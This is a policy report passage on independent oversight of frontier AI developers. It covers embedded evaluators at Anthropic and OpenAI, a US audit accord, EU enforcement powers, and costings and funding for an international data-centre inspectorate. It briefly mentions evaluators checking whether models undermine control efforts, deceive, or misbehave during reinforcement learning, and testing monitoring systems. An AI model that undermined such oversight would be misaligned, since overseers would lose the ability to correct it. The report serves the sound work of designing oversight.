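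Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's staff can share most information with them, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). METR can publish without the company's approval, but Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

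METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can also publish freely. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, which studies biological risks, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

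OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, each with a narrower task.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for signs that models undermine efforts to control them |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and test the monitoring systems |
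| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

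Apollo Research also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that they get less access than employees. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

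Even when inspectors get generous access, the public may have little evidence to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's study of the pace of development. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others speed up dangerous research (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). An international agency would face the same conflict, as the IAEA does when it keeps inspection data confidential.

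The number of evaluators is also small. Anthropic compared its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). METR also lacks the legal powers of bank examiners and works at Anthropic with the company's permission.

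The White House has encouraged outside audits without making them compulsory. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with four layers of control, as described in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026):

- Companies monitor their models during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
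- A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and makes the company fix problems.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

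The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, and to test the models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that offer the most capable models have extra duties under the law, which presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group. The law doesn't cover military AI or give the Commission the right to inspect a data centre in China or the United States. Illinois will also use domestic law to require outside audits of large AI developers from 2028.

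The US–China dialogue involves no inspectors, but the two governments planned to use it to share good practices for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

None of these arrangements is an international inspectorate, and no outside body can enter data centres in several countries, compare their chips with a declaration and report a violation to other governments. The company arrangements could still be useful practice, because evaluators and developers are learning how to share sensitive evidence and handle disagreements about publication.

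### How many inspectors would 100 data centres need?

Suppose an agreement covers 100 large data centres with 100,000 AI chips each. An agency could send inspectors every three months or station two inspectors at each site. The estimate below uses these assumptions for periodic visits:

- Each site gets four visits a year.
- Three inspectors spend three days at the site and two days travelling.
- They make 230 random chip checks per visit, which takes about five of their nine inspector-days on site. They use the other four to examine instruments, seals and records.
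- Each inspector spends 47 days a year in the field, which is about the IAEA average if that agency has 300 inspectors.

The agency would need

100 sites × 4 visits × 3 inspectors × 5 days = 6,000 field days

and 6,000 / 47, or about 128 inspectors.

For resident inspection, two inspectors are at each site on 250 weekdays a year, for one shift a day. Each inspector works 220 days after leave and training. This gives

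100 sites × 2 inspectors × 250 days = 50,000 field days

and 50,000 / 220, or about 228 inspectors.

Both estimates assume that an inspector costs €250,000 a year, including pay, benefits, training and either travel or housing. They also assume that the agency employs 150 analysts, programmers, technicians and managers at €200,000 each, and spends €200,000 a year on equipment for each site.

| | Periodic visits | Two residents per site |
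|---|---|---|
| Field days a year | 6,000 | 50,000 |
| Inspectors | 128 | 228 |
| Cost of inspectors | €32 million | €57 million |
| Other staff | €30 million | €30 million |
| Equipment | €20 million | €20 million |
| **Total a year** | **€82 million** | **€107 million** |

The IAEA's average cost of €12,200 per field day gives a similar total for periodic visits, about €73 million. For resident inspectors, the same average would give €610 million, which is far too high because each extra field day costs much less than the average.

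Resident inspectors would therefore provide more than eight times as many field days for about 30 per cent more money. They could also detect a fast violation sooner. An operator who removed 10,000 of the 100,000 chips could finish a banned run of 10²⁵ operations between quarterly visits. Resident inspectors who checked ten chips at random each day would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing within three days.

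But two resident inspectors working normal weekdays would be present for only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Cameras and other instruments would have to cover the rest. To keep two inspectors at every site around the clock, in three shifts a day, the agency would need almost 1,000 inspectors and about €299 million a year. If each site had a team as large as the one in Votkinsk, the agency would need 3,000 inspectors and €800 million a year.

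Resident inspectors might also become too friendly with the people they were checking. The agency could rotate them between sites, but they would then have to learn how each new data centre worked. Companies might accept occasional visitors more readily than foreigners who were there every day.

Neither total includes experts who can examine advanced models. Thirty of them at €600,000 each would add €18 million, which is affordable if only this group is paid that much. The totals also leave out the cost of searching for undeclared data centres and of the escorts that host countries would have to provide.

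Hiring would probably take longer than raising the money. If an AI agency trained eleven new inspectors a year, as the IAEA recently did, it would need more than 20 years to train 228 people. Even if it trained 40 a year and nobody left, it would need almost six years.

### Ways to pay

An agency with two resident inspectors per site would cost about a quarter more than the OPCW. Its members could pay compulsory dues, as members of existing agencies do, which would prevent a company from cutting off funding for the inspectors checking it. But the United States and China would have the most data centres to inspect, and if they together owed 45 per cent of the dues, as they do at the IAEA, they could leave the agency about €48 million short by not paying.

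Fees on AI developers would avoid dependence on a few governments and could rise with the number of sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates. If six large developers split the €107 million equally, each would pay about €18 million. But the agency might become reluctant to upset the companies that fund it. To reduce this risk, governments could set the fee by law and collect it themselves, so a company could not withhold money after an unfavourable report.

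A fee on chips would spread the cost more widely. If owners paid for each of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the agency would need about €5.30 per chip a year, a very small amount for a chip that might cost $30,000. Governments could instead charge the few manufacturers when they sell new chips. That fee would be easier to collect.

An annual fee would give owners a reason to leave chips off their declarations, although €5.30 is too little to tempt many. A fee on new chips would avoid this but would bring in less money when sales fell. If the agreement slowed the building of data centres, the agency could lose income while still having to inspect all the old chips.

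A reserve could keep inspectors working through a year of late payments. The agency would need about €48 million to replace the American and Chinese dues for one year. Members could build this reserve over five years by paying about €9.6 million extra annually, or 9 per cent of the budget.

| Source of money | Known failure it could prevent | New failure it might cause |
|---|---|---|
| State dues | Developers controlling the pay of their own evaluators | A large state withholding dues to weaken AI inspections |
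| Developer fees | Budgets that stay fixed while the number of sites grows | Inspectors avoiding conflict with companies that fund them |
| Chip fees | A cash crisis caused by one or two governments | Hidden chips, or a fall in income when sales drop |
| One-year reserve | Inspections stopping because dues arrive late | States treating the reserve as permission to pay late |

Combining chip fees with state dues would probably be safest. Chip fees could pay for routine inspections, whose cost depends on the number of chips and sites. State dues could pay for investigations and the search for undeclared data centres, which companies have little reason to fund. The agency could limit the reserve to loans that cover late dues. It could also suspend a member's vote after one year without payment, as the CTBTO does. If the United States and China stopped paying permanently, the reserve would give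 other members about a year to find new money or decide which inspections to stop.
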